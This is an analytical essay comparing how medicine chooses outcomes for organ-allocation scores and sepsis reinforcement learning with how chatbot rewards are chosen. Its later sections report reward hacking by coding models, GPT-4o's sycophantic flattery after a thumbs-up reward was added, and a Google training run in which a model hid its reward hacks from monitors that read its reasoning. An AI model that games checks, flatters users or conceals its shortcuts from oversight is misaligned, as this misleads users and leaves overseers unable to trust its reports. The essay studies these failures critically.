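In 2007 the network's kidney committee presented a score called Life Years From Transplant. It estimated how much longer a patient would live with a new kidney than on dialysis, counting a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year. The score was meant to gain more years of life from each kidney, much like the British liver score, but without a five-year limit. It would have given younger patients many of the kidneys that older patients were then receiving.

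Patients and doctors objected, and the committee gave up the score. It then proposed matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this might violate age discrimination law. The rule that took effect in December 2014 is a compromise. Waiting time still matters most, but the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. The rule also counts waiting time from the first day of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later, which helps people whose doctors were slow to refer them.

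Consultation therefore changed the rule's aim, which audits and better data could not have done. The new rule gains fewer years of life than the abandoned score was meant to, and patients waited under the old rule during the debate. The public deserves only part of the credit or blame, because the law stopped the second proposal.

### How the lung weights were set

Lung allocation changed next, through a more deliberate method. The old American rule sorted patients into 36 classes, based on distance from the donor, blood type and other factors, before comparing how ill they were. A very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore lose the lungs to a much less urgent patient at 249.

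Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain how the lung committee replaced these classes with a single score. Analysts first found the weights that best reproduced the old rule's rankings for adult donors' lungs. These were 81% for closeness to the donor, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age.

The committee then invited people to compare the possible factors two at a time. The 196 volunteers generally favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients whose biology makes a match hard to find. They ranked efficiency low, except for those who worked for the organisations that collect organs. The volunteers, many of them transplant professionals, are not a fair sample of patients, let alone the public, but nearly all of them disagreed with the 81%.

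The committee had also planned to count survival for only one year after transplant, but some volunteers wrote that this was too short. Analysts found that they could predict five-year survival about as reliably, so the committee switched to five years. In 2015, British officials heard a similar complaint about the time limit in their liver score but did not change it.

After simulating ten sets of weights, the committee chose those in the first column. The second column shows the weights since May 2026.

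| Factor | March 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival over one year without a transplant (shorter scores higher) | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having once donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
| Closeness to the donor | 10% | 15% |

The two survival factors had equal weights, but that does not make them equally important for every patient. Someone also had to decide how many points each extra day is worth. Under the 2023 score, if d is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and D the number in the five years after one, the points are

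urgency = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

outcome = 25 × D/1826.

A patient about to die gets all 25 points for urgency, one expected to live for half the year gets only 4.2, and one expected to survive the whole year gets none. By contrast, each extra year of expected life after a transplant is worth the same 5 points. The committee gave strong priority to people in immediate danger and little to people in moderate danger, a judgment that readers can't infer from the figure of 25%.

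According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, simulations by Valapour and colleagues had predicted 36% to 47% fewer deaths on the waiting list, with the largest falls when distance had a low weight. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that transplant rates rose and waiting-list deaths fell in early analyses of the real score. However, patients with blood type O began to get fewer transplants, which the simulations had not predicted, and OPTN had to give them more points within six months.

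### The fight over distance

A ranking affects who gets an organ only if people follow it. In 2024, organ procurement organizations gave about 15% of lungs to patients out of turn, often because many patients at the top of the list were at distant hospitals and working through those offers took hours. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the problem to the 2023 score and pressed for a change.

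Twelve members of the lung committee voted on 17 November 2025 to leave the weights unchanged and keep monitoring for a few more months, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). Out-of-turn transplants had already begun to fall. Members also worried about children and about short patients, who are mostly women and already wait longer for lungs that fit. The committee was told to name a fallback in case the board insisted on acting, and nine members chose the option that raised the weight on distance to 15%. The board adopted that option three days later as an emergency measure.

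The board also changed how quickly points fall with distance, which made the effect larger than the increase from 10% to 15% alone would have. Based on the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor had a 1.3-point advantage over one 1,000 nautical miles away under the 2023 score, and has a 9-point advantage under the new one.

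Suppose the nearer patient would survive the coming year without a transplant and the two patients are otherwise alike. Under the old formula, the distant patient ranked equally if they were expected to live only 275 days of that year without a transplant. Under the new formula, they rank equally if they are expected to live only 102 days.

Few pairs of patients are that far apart, and the simulated effect on the whole list was small. The typical lung would travel about 100 nautical miles less. Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, though the rise could be due to chance, and children and the shortest patients would get slightly fewer transplants. The weights protect patients only if hospitals follow the ranking, so HRSA's case is reasonable if the new score gets more people to follow it, but the simulations did not show that it would.

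The reaction was much stronger than one would expect from those figures. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to officials in February asking them to explain the decision. By the summer, nearly 350 people had used the foundation's website to submit comments, and its staff were working with the main international society of heart and lung transplant doctors. The society held that OPTN had not met its own standard of evidence.

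Opponents of the change don't agree on what should replace it. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two doctors from Tampa asked for the old weights back to help older patients with scarred lungs. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member of the network, also wanted the old weights back. But if distance had to count for more, he suggested taking the points from those given to children, who would still rank far ahead with 15 points instead of 20. The emergency measure expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently, and OPTN does not appear to have announced a decision since comments closed in July.

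Nobody had calculated the old weight of 81%, so nobody could have campaigned against it. That figure isn't directly comparable with 15%, since a weight means little without the scale it applies to. Publishing the weights helped patients, because they learned what the board had changed and could say which part they objected to. Officials may still conclude that publishing weights only causes trouble.

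Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, see the difficulty of agreeing on values as a main obstacle to using algorithms for such decisions. They note that training a model on past decisions to predict what people would choose could avoid this problem. But the model would then copy the values behind those decisions. For example, a model trained on the old lung rankings would have learned to give most weight to distance.

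### Making developers explain themselves

A hospital that wants a sepsis alert can't spend years consulting the public. A faster approach is to require whoever picks the outcome to explain the choice, and three documents now call for such an explanation in different ways.

TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist, asks authors to define and justify their outcome. PROBAST+AI (2025) asks people reviewing published models to check whether the developers determined the outcome appropriately and in the same way for every patient, and whether that outcome fits the reviewer's purpose. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which Obermeyer and colleagues wrote for organisations that use such models, goes further. It tells them to list their algorithms and record both what each one should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. It then tells them to test whether equal scores mean equal need in different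 groups, and to retrain or stop using any model that fails.

Writing down the ideal outcome can quickly expose a problem. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. No record stated which patients had had it, so the developers used a proxy that clinicians had approved, low blood pressure combined with high blood lactate. When they checked whether the proxy suited everyone, they saw that it might not work for neurological patients, whose doctors deliberately keep their blood pressure high with drugs. The team could then test the model separately by reason for admission. Someone who knows how the hospital treats its patients can check a proxy this way without new data.

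Compliance looks poor, though most of the evidence is about older models. Few of the models published between 2015 and 2019 came with the codes that defined their outcome, and Martin and colleagues say that developers of models with several outcomes rarely state the risk estimand. TRIPOD+AI appeared in 2024, so its effect can't be judged from the older models. No one seems to have counted how many hospitals have followed the playbook.

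Even full compliance would achieve less than it seems to, because a developer can meet the reporting requirement by truthfully writing "We predicted cost because we had the cost data." The three teams in Kernahan's review disclosed that their labels did not fit their aims, and published anyway. Disclosure helps only if a reader can act on it, by rejecting the paper, declining to buy the model or demanding another outcome. The playbook is stronger here because it is written for the organisation using the model, which can switch it off. But that organisation may also be saving money with the model, which would give it a reason to keep using it.

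## What can general AI training learn from medicine's choice of outcomes?

A clinical prediction model estimates an outcome, and people decide how to act on the estimate. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer system searches for the actions that bring the most *reward*, a number that its designers attach to good and bad results. The designers therefore choose an outcome, as the managers with one free place did, but their choice also determines what the system does or recommends. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly in this way. Researchers had tried reinforcement learning in intensive care before ChatGPT existed.

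### A reward for being alive after 90 days

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommends treatment for sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that it sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and works out which of 25 treatments would most reduce deaths in each state. Each treatment combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system learned from old hospital records, so it never experimented on patients.

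Its reward was simple. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a course of treatment earned 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and lost 100 if the patient died. Let p be the chance of survival with a given treatment. Leaving aside a small discount for later results, the treatment's expected reward is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100,

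so the treatment with the highest reward is the one with the best chance of 90-day survival.

This reward gives 100 points for any patient alive on day 90, whether the patient is in a coma or back at work, and even if the patient dies on day 91. Models of "poor outcome" after cardiac arrest instead group severe disability with death.

The researchers who replaced the reward were mostly worried about something more technical. Doctors make many decisions over a stay in intensive care, and a single result at the end doesn't show which of them helped. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore gives a reward after every step. A separate model predicts the patient's risk of death f before the step and f′ after it, and the reward is the fall in the log-odds:

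r = log[f/(1 − f)] − log[f′/(1 − f′)].

This solves the timing problem but also changes what counts as success:

| Change in predicted risk of death | Deaths avoided per 100 patients | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 20% to 10% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 55% to 45% | 10 | 0.40 |

Avoiding one death among low-risk patients is rewarded more than avoiding ten among patients with about a 50% risk of death. The study used log-odds because its predicted risks varied over a fairly small range, so the distortion in its data was probably milder than in the table. Still, few doctors would have agreed to those weights if someone had proposed them openly.

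*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out another flaw. The predicted risk depends on how doctors treated earlier patients. This is the asthma problem again, except that the system would earn a reward for moving patients into a dangerous condition that doctors had usually treated well.

Critics of the AI Clinician also objected that its advice often differs from what doctors think best. This disagreement is weaker evidence against the reward, because the doctors could be wrong, or the old records could make a drug look harmful if doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients.

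Recent work has not settled on a replacement. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, from 2025, still rewards survival alone, with 15 points if the patient lives and −15 if the patient dies. Other papers combine several aims. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* gives 15 points if the patient avoids kidney injury for three days and −15 if not, and subtracts 1.75 for each interval of low blood pressure during surgery. Preventing one kidney injury therefore counts as much as preventing about 17 intervals of low pressure (30/1.75). *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* aims to bring a wounded soldier's pulse and blood pressure into a target range with as little fluid as possible, so its goal takes scarcity into account.

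Another approach, *inverse* reinforcement learning, infers a reward from doctors' past decisions. *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* mentions a sepsis system that uses it. With this approach, designers don't have to write a reward themselves, but the system copies the values behind the earlier decisions, as does a model trained on past organ allocations.

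### How developers reward a chatbot

No one can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers use substitutes. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains them to medical readers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to imitate example answers written by hired contractors. Next, raters rank several of the model's replies to the same question, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

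The usual formula for turning rankings into rewards gives the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If two-thirds of raters prefer A, its reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The model then favours A for everyone, including people like the third of raters who preferred B. An average utility for a disability has the same effect on people who disagree with it.

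Developers also use ratings from ordinary users, and tasks that a computer can check:

| Source of reward | What it records | What developers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Which reply a rater ranks higher | Whether the reply is helpful, true and safe |
| Users | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the reply did the user any good |
| Automatic checks | Whether code passes its tests or a sum has the right answer | Whether the work does what the person needed |

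Each of these can fail to match its construct. A rater may not notice a mistake in a confident answer about medicines, and a user may enjoy bad advice. A coding model can pass the tests by writing a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Some checks come much closer to the construct than others. A computer-checked proof is very nearly what a mathematician wants, but a thumbs-up for relationship advice is a poor measure of whether the relationship improved.

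### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Within days the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

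The update included several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and two possible replies get these scores:

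| | Main reward | Predicted user rating |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Raising the weight from 40% to 45% would therefore make training favour flattery over candour, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

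Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, general chat and personality mostly looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they had been told to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch.

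### What makes a good medical answer?

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses doctors' judgments to evaluate chatbots' answers to health questions. It is a test rather than a reward, but it involves the same choice of what to count. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build 5,000 realistic conversations, with checklists containing 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets. A reply's score is then, in essence,

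points earned, less penalties / most points available.

In an invented example, a doctor writes a checklist for grading replies to a man with chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining why in plain words and 4 for asking about other symptoms. It loses 6 for stating a diagnosis with unjustified certainty. A reply that only tells him to call an ambulance scores 10 out of a possible 18, or 0.56. One that does everything on the list, including the overconfident diagnosis, scores 12 out of 18, or 0.67. If the doctor had set the penalty at 9, the second reply would score 0.50 and rank below the first.

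These weights are more open than a thumbs-up, since anyone can read them and object to a particular one. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor, who called physician-written criteria a very good way to do such evaluations. But doctors chose the weights, and patients might give more points for being listened to or hearing about the cost. The benchmark also scores the reply, and nobody followed up a patient to see whether the advice worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported OpenAI's claim that its latest models did better than doctors on the test, which means that their replies met more of the criteria.

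Yu and colleagues argue that human values enter at every stage of making and using medical AI. Their main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disorder. Two years of daily growth hormone injections might add a couple of centimetres to his height or nothing, with rare side effects. He may think even a small chance is worth it, while his doctor or insurer may not. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this one case from the viewpoints of the doctor, the insurance company and the parents. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes a similar demonstration, in which GPT-4 recommended treatment when acting as a hormone specialist and gave a scientific-sounding case for refusing it when acting as an insurer.

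When a user gives no viewpoint, the model's answer reflects its training text and its raters. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, relied on only about 40 contractors, whom the company had screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the question of which values a model contains as a question of whose values they are. They look for guidance to medical decision analysis, which separates probabilities from utilities, but concede that it can't reconcile parties whose utilities conflict. Officials had the same difficulty with the lung waiting list.

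Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's colleagues, has since led a proposal for labels that would tell doctors and patients what a clinical AI tool prioritises, such as saving money or respecting patients' choices. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* summarises the proposal. The labels should suit a tool with one purpose, but they would be harder to write for a chatbot that switches from approving a treatment to refusing it when someone adds a sentence to the question.

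### Does the data at hand decide the objective?

Hospitals used cost as an outcome because insurers already recorded it. ChatGPT's ratings are similarly easy to collect because people give them while using the product, without being paid.

Automatically checked tasks may have an even larger influence. A developer can let a model attempt a programming problem a million times and score every attempt in seconds, but somebody has to read an original research paper to judge it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) observes that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. AI systems have improved rapidly on these, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the leading AI agents produced.

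We would expect this pattern if the available checks steer training, but it doesn't prove that they do, because Kapoor and colleagues are writing about evaluation, and open-ended research may just be harder. Progress on open-ended research is also harder to see, for the same reason it is harder to reward.

AI developers have more freedom to choose outcomes than most hospitals do, since they can pay for labels that don't exist yet. For example, contractors ranked InstructGPT's replies, and doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria. Labels that reflect long-term outcomes are harder to buy, because a rater judges a reply a minute after reading it, when nobody knows whether the advice will turn out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That resembles the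 complaint about the liver score's five-year limit, and the remedy has a similar weakness, because someone can remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

Available data limits the choice of objective less in general AI than it did for the cost-based score. It mostly affects how much money developers must spend to train for a given objective.

### Can a high score justify the reward?

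In the palliative care example, the developers tested their model on the outcome it was trained to predict, death, so the test could not show them that this was the wrong outcome. The GPT-4o launch had much the same problem, because OpenAI had added ratings to the reward and also used them as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If flattery raises ratings, training rewards it and the tests count this fault as an improvement.

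InstructGPT is a milder case. Yu and colleagues report that raters preferred its output to that of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. This impressive result showed that training on rankings works, but it couldn't establish whether raters prefer what users need.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse than it is in prediction. Suppose a reply's reward R is its true quality Q plus an error E, and that across possible replies Q and E are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Then the average quality of replies with reward R is

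E[Q | R] = R/2,

measuring from the average reply. A reply that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better, and the other 2 points are error. A hospital that ranks patients by a flawed score has the same trouble at the top of its list, but the patients don't change in response to the score. Training changes the model so that it produces more of whatever scored well, errors included. If some kinds of reply have very large errors, the model can end up producing mostly those.

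But OpenAI's standard evaluations also missed the problem, even though they did not use thumbs-up data, so a separate test helps only if it measures what has gone wrong.

### Keeping one measure out of the training

Obermeyer's team exposed the problem with the cost-based score by comparing it with patients' chronic conditions, which the model had not learned to predict. A similar test for sycophancy is fairly easy to devise. A tester can ask factual questions twice, adding the second time that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to that answer. The tester doesn't have to decide how warm a chatbot should be. The test would miss subtler cases, such as too much praise for a poor essay, where testers must first agree on how good the essay is.

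Training can accidentally affect a measure that people rely on as a check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. This was an implementation error rather than a value choice, since nobody at Google had decided that a model should conceal its shortcuts.

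The figures come from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Google discovered this because it could also inspect the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which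 is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less often. The run was small, and no Gemini product came from it.

Medicine has a rough parallel in readmissions, which became a less reliable measure once Medicare began penalising hospitals for them. Google's remedy in AI training is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful as a check but leaves some undesirable reasoning uncorrected.

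### Who notices first?

Users complained about GPT-4o soon after the update, and OpenAI acted within days. A patient group objected to the liver score's time limit three years before the scheme began. In both cases, people outside the organisation saw a problem that it had missed or set aside in its own measurements.

Users complained about GPT-4o, but users had also given it the high ratings. People may like a compliment when they get one and dislike finding out later that the model compliments everybody. A thumbs-up records only the first reaction. OpenAI learned about the second from written complaints, which is a reason to read complaints as well as collect ratings.

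People cannot see some of the faults that affect them. No patient could have known that the cost-based score ranked Black patients too low, because each saw at most their own result. A user would not have spotted the silent shortcuts in Google's training run either. Someone whose delusion is encouraged by a chatbot may be the least likely to object, and the harm may fall on a relative who never used it. Asking affected people is therefore much more useful for faults they can recognise than for faults that appear only in comparison with other people.

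### Where the comparison breaks down

An auditor can identify and replace the single outcome variable in a cost-based score, but a chatbot's training combines many rewards, and developers change them often. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each combining many small adjustments that the company had tested separately. An audit of one version may not apply to the next. Obermeyer's team could change the outcome variable and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can seldom run such a controlled experiment on a commercial chatbot because they can't retrain it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common. This could help developers find the cause of a fault like sycophancy before they release a model.

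General AI also often lacks anything like a blood test. Blood pressure and HbA1c gave Obermeyer's team evidence of illness that did not depend on spending, but no laboratory can measure whether a reply to a grieving person was kind enough. Medicine's advantage is limited, though, because no blood test measures need, and even a good reference measure doesn't settle disagreements about values. Yu and colleagues give the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine. Doctors can check its estimates against a direct but more laborious measurement. Including race made the estimates more accurate, yet hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended an equation without race in 2021. The task force wanted to balance accuracy with equity, and no measurement could have determined the right balance.

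AI developers are ahead of medicine in one respect. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and it already discouraged sycophancy when the flattering update came out. Critics could therefore hold the company to its own standard. Kernahan and colleagues had no such document for the medical projects they reviewed. But the Model Spec did not prevent the launch, because no launch test checked for sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

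### Do these choices really pass unnoticed?

Passi and Barocas found that the team selling car-loan leads never reconsidered what a good lead was. AI developers have thought more about whether they are rewarding the right thing. Researchers have written about misspecified rewards for years and published many examples of models exploiting them. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Google's safety report has a section on cheating and *specification gaming*, another name for reward hacking. This attention seems to be helping. On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

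OpenAI did not notice how one particular combination of changes affected a risk it already knew about. Medicine's experience confirms that a known risk needs its own test, but is otherwise of limited help with this kind of oversight.

The comparison with medicine is more useful for separating two kinds of problem, as Jacobs and Wallach do. Reward hacking is usually a failure to measure something people agree on. Nearly everyone wants code that works, not a program that only recognises its tests. But people disagree about the goal itself when they disagree about how candid a chatbot should be with an anxious patient, or whether it should side with a 14-year-old or his insurer over growth hormone. Better checks appear to have reduced the first kind of problem, but they can't resolve the second. Developers would still have to decide how a model should answer when nobody has specified whose side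 it should take. In medical AI, Yu and colleagues found that explicit attention to human values had been largely absent.
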